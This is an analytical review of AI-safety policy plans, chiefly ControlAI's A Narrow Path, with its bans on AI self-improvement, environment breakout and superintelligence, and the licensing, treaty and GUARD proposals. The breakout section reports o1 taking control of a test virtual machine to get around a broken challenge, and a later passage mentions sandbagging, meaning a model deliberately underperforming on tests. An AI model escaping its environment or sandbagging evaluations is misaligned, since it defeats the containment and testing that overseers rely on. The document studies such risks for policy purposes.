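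Hausenloy and colleagues themselves provide much of the evidence against their plan on this point. They reject checking models only after training, because a system might improve rapidly during training. They also note that some abilities of current models became apparent only after millions of people had used them. The same technology would have both problems inside MAGIC. They answer that MAGIC would develop different designs with predictable limits, but concede that there is little empirical evidence for such designs.

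On that evidence, the opponents are right about training larger models of the present kind. Their objection does not apply to theoretical work or to experiments below the limit, but those need no exemption. Miotti and Wasil come close to accepting this when they write that MAGIC could develop powerful systems once its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence of safety. If that condition had to be met before any training above the limit, the plan would differ little from MIRI's, which also ends with a jointly monitored project. But elsewhere they exempt MAGIC from the moratorium. The treaty does not resolve the ambiguity, because its agency would research highly powerful AI but Article II does not exempt the agency. Miotti kept the joint laboratory in *A Narrow Path* and called it GUARD.

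### Cognitive emulation

One of the safer designs that Hausenloy and colleagues mention came from Conjecture, Miotti's employer. *Cognitive Emulation* (February 2023) proposed systems that reason in human-like ways and stay within roughly human limits. The company wanted a program that was "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". It planned to copy the steps of human thought, not the brain's neurons.

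Conjecture used the word "Magic" for any computation that works without anyone knowing why, which includes most of what happens inside a modern neural network. Developers usually make their systems more capable by adding more Magic. *Cognitive Emulation* proposed that they instead build a system from parts they understood, use as little Magic as possible and keep track of where it was. The test was whether an organisation could replace its human staff with these systems without much change in how it behaves. Researchers could then use the systems to speed up work on aligning superintelligence. Conjecture acknowledged that this was a slower route to AGI and that a malicious user could still do harm.

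The company withheld most technical details because its competitors were racing to build more powerful AI. That was consistent with its fears, but it left outsiders with little to assess. Several readers of *Cognitive Emulation* asked for a concrete research path, and one called the post a wish rather than a research agenda. Others thought the project had started years too late, or pointed out that earlier attempts to build AI from understandable parts had done far worse than deep learning. The idea of human limits also had a problem, since thousands of copies running at high speed could achieve things no group of people could, even if each reasoned like a person.

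One reader asked whether cognitive emulation could spread only if lawmakers banned its rivals. A few months later, Hausenloy and colleagues effectively said yes, writing that such designs could not compete with opaque models given more computing power. Cognitive emulation therefore needed the moratorium, and the case for MAGIC in turn relied on something like cognitive emulation working.

The idea gradually became more modest. Conjecture's later product page, *Cognitive Emulation*, described language models trained for specific, predictable tasks and combined into automated workflows. In December 2024, *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) presented the problem as one of software engineering. Leahy and Alfour wanted AI to carry out the kind of written instructions a manager might give an intern, in programs that engineers could test and maintain.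 They called the field "nascent, informal, and full of slop", so the predictable systems that MAGIC would need were evidently still some way off. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down, and he joined ControlAI as its US director.

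## What does A Narrow Path forbid for twenty years?

*A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and his ControlAI colleagues, is a plan to stop anyone from building superintelligence for at least twenty years. Their earlier proposals relied mainly on limits on computation. The new plan keeps such limits and adds bans on particular kinds of AI, which apply no matter how little computation a system needs.

In their launch post, Miotti and colleagues divide the plan into three phases. Phase 0, called Safety, consists of laws and institutions that countries should introduce immediately, including the twenty-year ban. Phase 1 would maintain the ban internationally, and Phase 2 would develop the science needed to build powerful AI that people can control.

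The post only summarises these measures. Miotti gave the reasons for them that month in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. ControlAI's 2025 brief for lawmakers, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, contains the most detailed rules. In its campaign strategy, *The Direct Institutional Plan*, ControlAI treats such briefs as a continuation of *A Narrow Path*, but this brief is stricter than the original in some places.

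### Why twenty years?

Miotti called the twenty-year figure "essentially a forcing function". Policy ideas are often so vague that nobody can tell whether they would work. With a fixed period, the planners could ask whether they expected all their measures, taken together, to hold for that long. He compared this to working through a mathematical proof rather than having a general feeling that a measure would help.

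The period also has to be long enough for governments to set up regulators, reach international agreements and lay the scientific foundations for safe AI. Miotti thought they could do this in less than twenty years, but he wanted a margin because such projects usually take longer than planned. He said people who know how slowly institutions form tend to think twenty years may be too short.

A Narrow Path estimates that superintelligence is three to fifteen years away. The lower figure is close to a forecast by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The higher one allows for a case where making models larger stops working well and progress comes from better algorithms. The twenty-year ban would therefore have to hold for five to seventeen years after somebody could otherwise have built a superintelligence.

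Twenty years is a demanding target, but it is only the minimum length for the ban. It is not based on an estimate of how long alignment research will take, so lifting the ban after twenty years might not be safe.

### No AIs improving AIs

Miotti considers this condition crucial because it protects the others. An AI that can improve itself or other AIs could soon exceed any limits a government sets. It would work at machine speed, and people could not follow what it was doing. Researchers call this runaway process of improvement an intelligence explosion.

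A Narrow Path forbids "found systems" from improving other found systems. Miotti and his colleagues coined the term for AIs produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by people, so that the ban would not cover ordinary software. David Wood, who chaired a webinar on the plan, listed its policy headings on his blog dw2 in November 2024. The heading for this policy covers AIs that improve other AIs "at machine speed".

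A Narrow Path would forbid AI from playing a major role in AI research. A company could still use AI to transcribe its developers' meetings, correct typing errors in code, or write trivial functions, but a language model could not train itself by adjusting its own parameters. Miotti's clearest example of what he wants to prevent is GPT-4 helping considerably to develop GPT-5.

The rule is uncertain for cases between these examples. Gus Docker, the podcast's host, asked about an OpenAI researcher who uses a language model to help write code and then uses the code to improve OpenAI's systems. Miotti did not answer yes or no, but said that companies should have protocols against recursive self-improvement and teach their staff that it is dangerous, and that courts could settle the edge cases.

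He was clearer about chip design. The policy does not cover it, so Nvidia could keep using AI to design its chips. This exemption keeps the rule narrow, but it also allows indirect progress toward more powerful AI, since better chips make larger training runs cheaper.

### No AIs that can break out of their environment

The second condition bans any AI that can leave the physical or virtual environment where its developers put it. Miotti compared such a system to a prisoner who can open the cell door. Every other safeguard depends on the AI staying in that environment.

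Miotti's evidence was a test that OpenAI had reported in September 2024. OpenAI gave its new model o1 a computer security challenge, but a fault made it impossible to solve in the intended way. By Miotti's account, o1 gained extensive control of the virtual machine (a simulated computer) running the test, then started a new environment and solved the challenge there. The model had crossed one boundary but had not left the server. Miotti acknowledged that people disagree about whether this counts as a breakout, and he wanted outside inspectors, not the companies, to decide such cases.

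Under the plan, a company would have to show that it was not developing models that can break out. If it discovered that a model could, it would have to remove or constrain that ability. Miotti said that if the company could do neither, the model should not exist. Docker suggested that companies had every reason to prevent breakouts anyway. Miotti answered that an AI with more access is often more useful in the short term, so a company can profit from taking the risk.

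ControlAI's brief adds that the regulator could forbid even access that the developer has authorised, if it is too broad to be safe. An assistant that reads its user's calendar with permission would presumably stay legal, but a trading program with unrestricted access to a hedge fund's computers might be forbidden even if the fund had agreed to it.

Whether an AI can break out depends on its environment as well as its abilities. An environment that contains one model may not contain the next, so a company would have to repeat the demonstration for each new model. This would be easiest inside the company's own laboratory, because after release, customers run models on systems the developer has never examined.

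### No unbounded AIs

An AI is unbounded if its developer cannot say in advance what it will and will not be able to do. Engineers calculate how many cars a bridge can carry before they build it, but AI developers cannot yet make such predictions. Miotti argued that without knowing the full extent of a system's abilities, nobody can rely on any other assumption about how it will act or fail.

The policy that enforces this condition requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system will not cause a specified harm. According to Wood's list, the original plan required a valid safety justification before a company could deploy a system. The 2025 brief also requires one before a company can develop a system.

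For narrow systems, a safety case may be easy to write. Miotti gave two examples, AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and a neural network that looks for cancer in medical images. If the neural network was trained only on such images and can output only text, its developer can be confident that it will not hack a computer. *Safety Cases*, a 2024 paper, calls this kind of reasoning an inability argument, meaning an argument that the system could not cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. The paper also describes arguments based on control, trustworthiness and deference.

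It is much harder to show that a general model is safe. For every capability that a country considers dangerous or illegal, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the developer would have to demonstrate that the model will not provide it. Miotti suggested that a developer might train a model without any chemical data and then show that it had not worked out the chemistry from other text. A general chatbot would be illegal if its developer could not make such an argument.

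Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that bounding general systems is possible in principle but "just hasn't been done". The condition is therefore much more restrictive than his examples suggest, and a strict regulator would have had to forbid most of the general-purpose models on sale in 2024. The brief seems less strict, since it calls for robust arguments that an AI "won't use" capabilities of concern, and a model might have such a capability without using it. But the condition would protect people less if a regulator accepted safeguards that users could bypass. Miotti and Wasil had faced the same difficulty in 2023, when they asked for proof of safety that experts did not know how to produce.

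### A limit on general intelligence

The fourth condition bans superintelligence itself. No AI may surpass humans at general tasks, so a single system that outperformed people across most kinds of intellectual work would be illegal. AlphaFold would remain legal because its superhuman ability is confined to predicting protein structures. Miotti reasons that because people can do AI research, an AI as generally competent as a person could do it too, and much faster, so more powerful systems would quickly follow.

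Nobody can measure general intelligence directly, so A Narrow Path uses computation as a proxy. Miotti openly acknowledged the proxy's weaknesses. He mentioned the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide computation between model size and training data. Developers who applied them got much better performance from the same amount of computation. The o1 model raised another problem because it improves its answers by using more computation while it runs, and a limit on training doesn't cover that.

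The plan therefore includes a second test, in which evaluators would give an AI the same tasks as people who work remotely on a computer. If the AI performed better than the people, the regulator would treat it as if it had crossed a compute threshold. Miotti wants governments to develop this test into a formal benchmark. He prefers it to multiple-choice exams, which developers can train their models to pass, and to reports that an AI has passed an IQ test. One reader of the launch post noticed that the plan's introduction cited an article about ChatGPT's IQ score as evidence that AI can rival humanity.

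The remote-worker test measures what the planners care about more directly than a count of operations does. But evaluators can run it only on a finished system, so a dangerous model would already exist by the time they identified it. A compute threshold applies before training begins.

The test also fits badly with Miotti's expectation that, even without superintelligence, AI would automate the vast majority of labour at current rates of progress. It is hard to see how this could happen if any AI that outperforms remote workers triggers the controls meant for the most powerful models. Narrow programs might replace workers one task at a time, but the regulator would have to decide when a collection of them amounted to a general one.

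### The regulator and its licences

ControlAI proposes turning AI safety institutes, which Britain and the United States already had, into independent national regulators that issue three kinds of licence.

| Licence | Who needs it | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers who want to train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | A detailed plan for reducing risks, including ways to shut down a system that poses an unacceptable risk |
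| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres operating above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | Tracking hardware and checking customers' identities |
| Application | Developers who build applications on a licensed model | Continued compliance with the safety rules, with automatic approval if the application adds no significant capabilities |

The three licences date from the original plan, since Wood's list from November 2024 names all of them. The figures may date from later, because they do not appear in Wood's list, the launch post or Miotti's interview. They show ControlAI's position in 2025 but may not match the thresholds of October 2024. Miotti mentioned a cap on the total computing power of each data centre, which he called "a pretty high limit" without giving a number. The brief has no such cap and only requires large facilities to have a licence.

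A Narrow Path sets its training threshold at ten times the limit in Miotti's 2023 treaty and lets developers exceed it with the regulator's approval. By the estimates given earlier, GPT-4 would have needed a training licence, but DeepSeek-V3 would not.

A rate of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s corresponds to about 50 H100 chips at the speed MIRI's team uses in its calculations. A facility running nonstop at that rate would need 10⁸ seconds, or just over three years, to perform 10²⁵ operations. The two thresholds therefore work well together, because nobody could quickly complete a training run that needs a licence in a single facility that doesn't need one. But the same facility could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in Miotti's treaty, in less than four months.

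The conditions for a training licence are less strict than the ban on unbounded AI. An applicant must present a risk plan that matches the voluntary commitments companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Since the brief also forbids developing any AI without a safety case, a company could meet those conditions and still be unable to train its model legally.

### Penalties and shutdowns

The four bans apply to small models as well as large ones. If a developer broke them, the regulator could withdraw its licences, delete its AI systems and pursue criminal charges. The original plan went further, letting the regulator dissolve a company and auction its assets in extreme cases. Because these penalties are severe and courts might still have to settle what the bans cover, companies would probably avoid any work that might be banned. That would make the bans safer than their wording suggests,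 but it would also prevent more useful work.

An AI Safety Board would set the thresholds and define the dangerous capabilities, with advice from a group of scientists. The Board could also order a company to shut down a model or an application.

Under the original plan, the developer or the company supplying the computing power would carry out a shutdown. One reader of the launch post worried that the cost would make them hesitate in an emergency. The reader suggested giving the regulator control of a shutdown switch and letting companies sue for damages if officials used it needlessly, then noticed that the plan already includes controls built into the chips. Until such chips are in wide use, the Board would still depend on companies to obey its orders promptly.

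In June 2025, Apart Research, which organises short research competitions on AI safety, held one on criticisms of the plan. Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* reproduces the summary of an entry by Gideon Daniel Giftson T, who criticised the plan for vague definitions, a weak technical basis for its rules on AI capabilities and an unfair licensing system. A reviewer highlighted the entry's point about sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. That would be a particular problem for the comparison with remote workers. Giftson thought even an amended plan could not guarantee twenty years without superintelligence. A competition entry is weak evidence, but the complaint about definitions also came up when the plan was first published, in an argument about AIs improving AIs.

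### Does the ban on AIs improving AIs cost too much?

A commenter on the launch post thought the plan would be better without this ban because it dealt with few dangers that the other three conditions did not already cover. The commenter also thought governments would either reject the ban as too unpopular or weaken it until it was useless, and preferred a less demanding plan that kept the other conditions and relied more on responding to dangers as they appeared.

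In practice, it is hard to decide what counts as a major role. Many programmers let an assistant write the first version of a function and then edit it. They could write the function themselves, but the assistant makes them faster. A Narrow Path doesn't say how much extra speed would make the assistant's contribution major, and AI companies would resist any strict definition because it would slow their research.

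One author replied on the launch post that the definition of found systems makes the ban much less burdensome, since it then covers only "a very small subset of all AI activities". In the last reply of that exchange, a commenter countered that nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT, consists of found systems, because optimisation methods such as gradient descent produce the numbers it runs on. If so, the ban would still be fairly burdensome.

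The rejoinder is right about which systems count. But the ban applies only when someone uses one found system to improve another, so doctors, lawyers and most programmers could use ChatGPT all day without breaking it. A Narrow Path was therefore right that the ban would leave most uses of AI alone.

A Narrow Path understates how much the rule would burden AI developers, whose whole business is improving found systems. Miotti acknowledged in his interview that Anthropic and OpenAI were already using their own models to speed up their engineers' work. The rule may even cover a standard way of training chatbots on human feedback. Developers commonly train a second neural network to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its scores to adjust the chatbot. Read literally, the rule would forbid this because one found system is improving another. A regulator could make an exception but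 would need some other way to tell acceptable improvements from dangerous ones.

The 2025 brief, which ControlAI wrote for lawmakers, weakens the authors' reply further. It bans AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems, "particularly those not directly written by humans". The word "particularly" extends the ban beyond found systems, and the brief also drops the phrase "at machine speed", so it bans some of what the original definition allowed.

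The critic has the weaker case on whether the ban on AIs improving AIs adds anything. If AI systems discover better training methods, developers can reach dangerous capabilities without crossing a compute threshold. Another commenter considered this the plan's main weakness, because regulating large data centres does little to stop algorithms from improving. The remote-worker test might catch the resulting system, but only after somebody had built it. The ban would apply earlier, but inspectors would have to monitor how a company's employees used its models.

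Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI able to improve itself would have reason, as people do, to fear the more capable system that resulted. If he is right, an AI is less likely to start improving itself on its own initiative. But this would do little to stop companies from using their models for AI research, as in Miotti's example of GPT-4 helping to build GPT-5.

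In 2024, an international group of scientists proposed the weaker rule that no AI should improve itself or other AIs without explicit human approval and assistance. This would let programmers keep their coding assistants. But as *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) points out, the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. An engineer who accepts thousands of lines of generated code after a quick look has approved them only formally.

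Import AI (2026) describes a still lighter approach from the think tank IFP, which published 23 "low-regret" policy ideas for automated AI research. The ideas would help governments direct computing power and talent towards new applications, and support research that makes the automation safer. A government could adopt them without agreeing that superintelligence threatens extinction, but shifting resources towards applications would not stop a determined company from automating its research.

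A Narrow Path rightly calls for a rule that takes effect before a dangerous system exists. The rule would be easier to enforce if it banned specific activities, such as letting an AI design and run training experiments on its own, instead of trying to define how much AI help is too much.

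## How would A Narrow Path keep the ban in place and end it?

Phase 1 of A Narrow Path, Stability, relies on international institutions to keep countries from abandoning their national bans. Phase 2, Flourishing, is a research programme that would let people build much more powerful AI under human control. Miotti, who co-wrote the paper, explained both phases on the Future of Life Institute podcast on 25 October 2024.

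### Why national bans would not last on their own

Under Phase 0, each country licenses its own developers and enforces the bans at home. Miotti expected that if foreign companies moved ahead, a government that had held back its own would question its rules and start to skirt them.

A single holdout could also defeat the effort, because a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone. Miotti therefore wanted a non-proliferation rule like the one for nuclear weapons. Every extra country or group with dangerous AI adds to the chance of an accident or an attack. The rule would also stop developers from publishing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of sufficiently powerful models, since nobody could take them back from a terrorist or a rogue state.

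Docker, the podcast's host, objected that controlling what everyone on Earth may develop would be authoritarian. Miotti replied that nobody may build a nuclear weapon in their backyard either, and that people are happy about it. He also argued that early controls would protect privacy, because inspectors now need to watch only a limited number of large data centres, whereas only mass surveillance could keep people safe if dangerous AI reached every household.

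This argument works well for large training runs, but less well for the ban on AIs improving AIs. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists monitoring AI researchers' computers and activities among the measures that a halt might need. Inspectors would probably need similar monitoring to enforce A Narrow Path's ban, at least inside AI companies.

### The International AI Safety Commission

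Miotti described two new international bodies to the Future of Life Institute. One is the International AI Safety Commission, which he modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects nuclear sites. The Commission would track the world's stock of computing power, check that each country had a licensing system and enforced the safety conditions, and help countries monitor one another.

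Inspections would focus on chips, as nuclear inspections focus on uranium. Miotti thought governments could begin with ordinary inspectors and add better technology later. The "gold standard" would be chips with built-in monitoring, which could show whether a training run was authorised, whether the operator's licence was still valid and how much computation the run was using. Such chips were still prototypes in 2024, but Miotti thought political agreement was more urgent.

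A Narrow Path also takes its proposed cap on the computing power of each data centre from nuclear arms control. Nuclear inspectors estimate a country's "breakout time", or how long it would need to make a bomb if it abandoned its commitments. With a cap on every site, a government breaking the AI treaty would have to smuggle in more chips and then wait for a long training run to finish.

For example, at ControlAI's later licensing threshold of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes just over three years. If a site's owner secretly installed ten times as many chips, the same run would take about 116 days. Inspectors would have to find the chips and governments would have to agree on a response within that time. Docker asked about developers who spread a run over many sites. Miotti answered that slow connections make this inefficient, and that the treaty's members would have to monitor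 and punish it.

The precedents he offered vary in strength. He cited the Biological Weapons Convention, but it has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large weapons programme after signing it. He also said the United States, China and Russia had all adopted a ban on human cloning, although the United States has no federal law against it. The IAEA is a better example because it does inspect. But most of its work is in countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, whereas the Commission would have to inspect the United States and China.

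According to Longterm Wiki's summary of his entry in Apart Research's 2025 competition, Gideon Daniel Giftson T wanted oversight to begin where companies make the chips, which would make a hidden stockpile harder to build. He also complained that the plan made no provision for rare, extreme "black swan" events.

### Why would a country join?

Docker asked why Nigeria would sign, since its government might think that powerful AI would speed up economic growth and that signing would mean giving this up. Miotti first answered that a superintelligence built abroad would threaten Nigeria too. He then said that, as a reward, members would share the results of a joint laboratory once its researchers had proved them safe.

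Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions, which Miotti described only in general terms. He thought war would follow if cooperation failed. One country would then have to force the others to stop, and he called forcing a nuclear power "quite tricky". He therefore thought governments should try cooperation first, though he did not rule out force. MIRI's agreement is more explicit. Members need not impose the ban on outsiders themselves, but they must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so, and a state may attack the facilities as a last resort.

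Giftson and a reviewer of his entry both thought the treaty in Phase 0 gave states too few incentives to sign. The timing makes this worse because the ban would burden countries immediately, but the joint laboratory belongs to Phase 1, and its research could take years to produce anything worth sharing.

### GUARD, the joint laboratory

The laboratory is called the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD). Miotti compared it to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that many European countries fund together. GUARD's scientists could do more advanced AI research than private companies, under security like that used for national defence. Companies could keep working within the national licences and bans.

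GUARD descends from MAGIC, which Hausenloy and colleagues had described as the world's only advanced AI facility. A Narrow Path adds a separate commission to do the monitoring. This could correct a flaw in Miotti's 2023 treaty, whose single agency would have judged its own research, but only if the commission or someone else outside GUARD decided whether GUARD's systems were safe. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that GUARD would release only what had passed a safety test, but he did not say who would administer it.

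Miotti wanted GUARD to build transformative AI, as distinct from superintelligence. His example was a more powerful AlphaFold that covered most of chemistry and biology. Such a system would have no goals of its own, but in the wrong hands it could help somebody design a new pathogen. Docker therefore doubted that Nigeria would ever receive the benefits. Miotti answered that GUARD could publish research that was safe by design and give riskier results only to the governments of participating countries.

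That is a sensible security policy, but it weakens the reward. Some of the most valuable discoveries would also be the most dangerous, and a small country couldn't know in advance which it would be allowed to see. Miotti also saw GUARD as a commitment to share wealth and power that might otherwise go to a single country, and for that purpose the rules for distribution matter as much as the research.

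One reader of the launch post by Miotti and colleagues called GUARD a variant of a Manhattan Project for AI, with a ban on competitors and more attention to international stability. The reader suggested that the industry might accept the plan more readily if GUARD sold shares and subscriptions, which would also speed up its work. But shareholders would press GUARD to release products early, a pressure that a laboratory without competitors is supposed to avoid.

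GUARD's safeguards partly address the objection to exempt laboratories. Secure buildings make theft less likely, joint ownership reduces the motive to race, and the ban on superintelligence gives the researchers a line they must not cross. But the researchers don't know where that line is, and they would be working closer to it than anybody else. Miotti acknowledged that, without a science of intelligence, people have "a really hard time drawing this line".

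The order of the phases makes the problem worse, because GUARD begins in Phase 1 and the science comes in Phase 2. If GUARD trained more powerful general systems before the science existed, its researchers could cross the line by accident. If they kept to narrow tools and theory until then, the objection would be much weaker, but members would wait longer for their reward and GUARD would hardly need an exemption. The second course is clearly safer and fits Miotti's AlphaFold example better.

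### Would the treaty hold in China?

ControlAI invited the criticism by hosting the 2025 competition with Apart Research. One entrant examined how Phase 0 would fare in China's political system, and two of the plan's authors commented on the draft. The entrant concluded that the plan depends on institutions China does not have, though an agreement with China would still be possible.

The plan's national regulators are supposed to be independent of politics, but in China the central government, local governments and the companies they support can all put pressure on a regulator. The entrant cited earlier trouble with independent regulation of electricity, and the authorities' last-minute halt to the payments company Ant Group's share offering in 2020. China also tends to enforce its existing AI rules in campaigns and according to political priorities. A regulator under this pressure might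 tolerate a series of incomplete reports until a company was approaching superintelligence with official help.

The entrant proposed requiring competence, transparency and outside verification instead of independence, using China's civil nuclear industry as the model. The IAEA inspects that industry alongside two Chinese bodies, the China Atomic Energy Authority and the National Nuclear Safety Administration. Both answer to ministries under Communist Party leadership, yet by most accounts the industry is well regulated.

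This is the most useful of the proposed repairs because China has already accepted what it requires. But as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, China chooses which civil sites to open to the IAEA and keeps its weapons sites closed. An AI treaty could not work on those terms, because a data centre on a military base can train a banned model as well as a commercial data centre can.

Local officials are another weak point. China's central government rewards them for growth, investment and prestige, so they have reasons to protect a successful AI company from inspectors. During the 2013–2017 campaign against air pollution, local governments in Hebei and Shandong underreported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment. They changed their behaviour only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. The entrant saw a similar risk in provinces that support local AI businesses, such as Anhui, which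 supports the speech-recognition company iFlytek.

The parties to a treaty can hardly say openly that they distrust one member's local officials, so the entrant suggested offering those officials equipment, training and standard procedures as technical help, which would also let outsiders observe their work. The entrant added that greater involvement by the central government and the Party might help, citing studies that associate it with more transparent food-safety regulation. But they were unsure about this second proposal, partly because it conflicts with the idea of an independent regulator.

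Companies might evade the rules. A Narrow Path assumes that they will have internal committees and compliance staff who take the law seriously. The entrant argued that such bodies are often weak in China's very competitive technology industry, and gave the example of Pinduoduo, a retailer whose apps exploited security flaws in Android phones to collect excessive data and interfere with rivals. The proposed fixes include better technical records of what chips have been used for, and Party officials inside the companies who would press for compliance. Both depend on the Chinese government wanting to scrutinise its own industry.

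Much of this is reasoning by analogy from smog, food and shopping apps. Frontier AI might turn out differently, because only a few companies can develop it and Beijing would watch them more closely than it watches factories in Hebei. The entrant similarly argued, in the plan's favour, that strong orders from the centre could impose safety rules quickly if China's leaders believed in them.

The entrant's most serious concern was that China and the United States might stop believing the threats behind a treaty. China has had difficulty making advanced chips at scale, so it could lose access to foreign chips if it broke a treaty. As its own factories improve, losing that access will matter less. Either country might then openly back a laboratory with military links that got around the treaty's rules, and the other would do the same. The entrant noted that the United States, as the leader, might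 see little reason to sign at all and may currently be the bigger obstacle.

A Narrow Path deals with defection by governments only in Phase 1. The entrant wanted incentives from the start, including sanctions, access to markets and monitored chips, prominent roles in GUARD, and exclusive use of its tested models. An early promise to share the profits of safe AGI could strengthen these incentives. However, the fixes conflict with each other. Tighter control from Beijing would make local officials obey, but it would also help China's leaders abandon the treaty, because the whole system would follow them.

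Another argument is that countries will hold back out of self-interest. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a moratorium serves a state's interests once the harm from losing control of AI is large enough relative to everything else at stake. The paper cites the 2023 summit and the new safety institutes as signs that governments have begun to take this harm seriously. But a government can easily set up an institute without deciding to give up a lead in AI.

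Persuading both governments that superintelligence is a real danger would do more to keep the ban in place than any inspection scheme, but A Narrow Path mostly assumes that they believe this. If China's leaders believed that superintelligence would destroy them along with everyone else, they would not want to build it even if they had their own chips. Without that belief, the treaty would depend on trade threats that weaken as Chinese manufacturing improves.

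### A science of intelligence

Phase 2 addresses the lack of any way to measure intelligence, a problem Miotti returned to throughout his interview. He defined intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals and treated it as a physical phenomenon, like temperature. People could tell hot water from cold long before thermometers existed, but they needed a scale to make precise predictions. AI researchers have no scale on which to place a mouse, a person and GPT-4.

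Developers have scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computation and data used in training. From these laws, a developer can predict that ten times as much computation should produce a better model, but not at what size it will match human programmers or become dangerously persuasive. Miotti wanted a theory that would allow such predictions before anybody trained the model.

He would begin with comparisons like the remote-worker test in Phase 0, asking, for example, whether Claude could do 80 or 90 percent of a salesperson's work. Most benchmarks only compare AIs with each other, which is of little use to governments. Scientists could then build a general theory from many comparisons with human workers.

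Docker was sceptical that the theory would come first. Engineers built steam engines by trial and error before anyone could properly explain how they worked. Miotti agreed that AI companies are working this way now. But he objected that engineers can learn from a factory explosion or a plane crash because most people are still alive afterwards, while an uncontrolled superintelligence might not leave anyone to try again.

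If governments could measure intelligence, they could find the level at which an AI would be able to overpower people. They would then set the legal limit below that level, with a safety margin. People could use any AI under the limit.

Miotti's comparison with nuclear weapons suggests that the safety margin would have to be large. The Manhattan Project's physicists could calculate whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere because they had a theory, but he conceded that some later explosions were far bigger than their designers expected. In the best-known case, the American Castle Bravo test of 1954 released about 15 megatons instead of the predicted six. A safety factor of two would not have covered that error, and the physics was much more mature than any science of intelligence is likely to be within twenty years.

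One scale may also not be enough. Temperature is a single quantity, but an AI can be superhuman at chemistry and poor at planning. A system might be dangerous because of one exceptional ability or an unusual combination of ordinary ones. Governments might need several limits and a theory of how abilities combine. Comparing AIs with human workers would help build that theory, but it would be of little use for abilities that no worker has.

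### AI that is safe by design

Measurement would let people predict how powerful a system will be, but they would also need a way to specify what it must do and must never do. Miotti suggested formal methods, in which engineers write a program's requirements mathematically and prove that the program meets them. His examples were software for military helicopters and nuclear plants. Formal proof is slow and expensive, but he thought researchers could start with a system's most important parts.

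The proof could also depend on assumptions. For example, a developer might show that a system could not cause a catastrophe if it had only a fixed amount of computing power and no internet access. This would be similar to the safety cases in Phase 0, but mathematics would replace some of the expert judgement. Miotti cited work by Yoshua Bengio and the researcher known as davidad at ARIA, a British government research agency, on a language for writing such specifications.

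Narrow AI might do some of the software checking. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had recently shown that AI could help prove mathematical theorems, and a similar tool built only to check software would not need the general abilities that the plan restricts.

Proving things about a neural network is much harder than these examples suggest. Helicopter software deals with quantities that engineers can define exactly, such as speed and altitude. Nobody knows how to define "do not help anyone make a weapon" as precisely for every possible conversation. The proof would also fail if someone later connected the system to the internet or gave it more computing power. Formal methods look most promising for narrow systems in fixed environments, which are already the easiest to show to be safe.

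### What would end the ban?

Before building a more capable system, developers would have to predict how powerful it would be, what it could and could not do, and how it might fail. They would also have to show that it would stay safely below the level at which it could overpower people. Miotti compared this to requiring the builder of a nuclear power station to show that heavy rain will not make it explode.

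These requirements give researchers a direction, but a regulator could not yet use them as a test. Miotti gave no scale, limit or safety margin, and could not have, because the science needed to set them does not exist. He also left open how much scientific agreement would be enough. Docker suggested that the world should wait as long as it takes to understand and align superintelligence, and that the twenty years are mainly something for people to unite around. Miotti agreed, so the end of the ban depends on scientific progress rather than on the twenty years.

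Even success in Phase 2 might not end the ban on superintelligence. The goal of Phase 2, as Miotti described it, is transformative AI as a tool under human control, whereas MIRI's plan ends with humanity building superintelligence safely. He also doubted the utopias that supporters of superintelligence promise, because people want incompatible things and only one person can be the best at something.

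The boundary between the two may be difficult to maintain. Miotti hoped transformative AI could automate anything people wanted to hand over, which conflicts with Phase 0's limit on general intelligence. Unless GUARD could automate all of this with narrow systems, governments would have to relax that limit before they had decided to allow superintelligence.

Giftson instead proposed a moratorium on all general AI until the tools for analysing it catch up. This would be simpler to enforce than a limit on intelligence, but it would stop far more useful work, and somebody would still have to decide when the tools were good enough. A reader of the launch post wanted a later phase devoted to increasing human intelligence, presumably so that people could better handle what they built.

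Controlled AI would give enormous economic and military power to whoever ran it. Miotti left people to decide democratically how to share the wealth and which work, including politics, to keep for themselves, though he thought political leaders should remain human.

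## What does the Compendium say must happen first?

Leahy, Alfour and colleagues think the public has to understand the danger of superintelligence before any plan to avert it can succeed. They wrote *The Compendium* in late 2024 to convince readers with no knowledge of AI that superintelligence could kill everyone. *A Narrow Path* mostly assumes that governments already believe this.

Leahy had the idea for the Compendium. He told the Future of Life Institute that the arguments about AI risk were scattered across blog posts and interviews, often in needless jargon. He also wanted to "drive a wedge" between people who oppose building AGI and people who warn about it but still want to build it. He said policymakers in Washington hear from safety advocates that AI will kill everybody, ask whether they should ban it, and can't understand why the advocates say no.

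Leahy said he could criticise anyone because his money didn't depend on anyone, but he was then running Conjecture, a venture-funded company that would have benefited from a ban on its competitors' methods. His and his co-authors' claims about those competitors therefore need checking.

### The argument in six steps

In their summary, Leahy and colleagues reason roughly as follows:

1. Developers are making AI more capable by brute force. They need more resources, such as chips and electricity, but few new ideas.
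2. People who believe in AGI as a cause are racing to build it with Big Tech's money, and they will soon have the support of governments.
3. Nobody has a theory of intelligence that could show where this progress will stop. The best available evidence is that AI keeps overtaking people on one benchmark after another.
4. An AI that can do everything a person can do on a computer can also do AI research. The authors count such a system as AGI.
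5. AGI would therefore grow quickly into superintelligence, and then into something so powerful that they compare it to a god.
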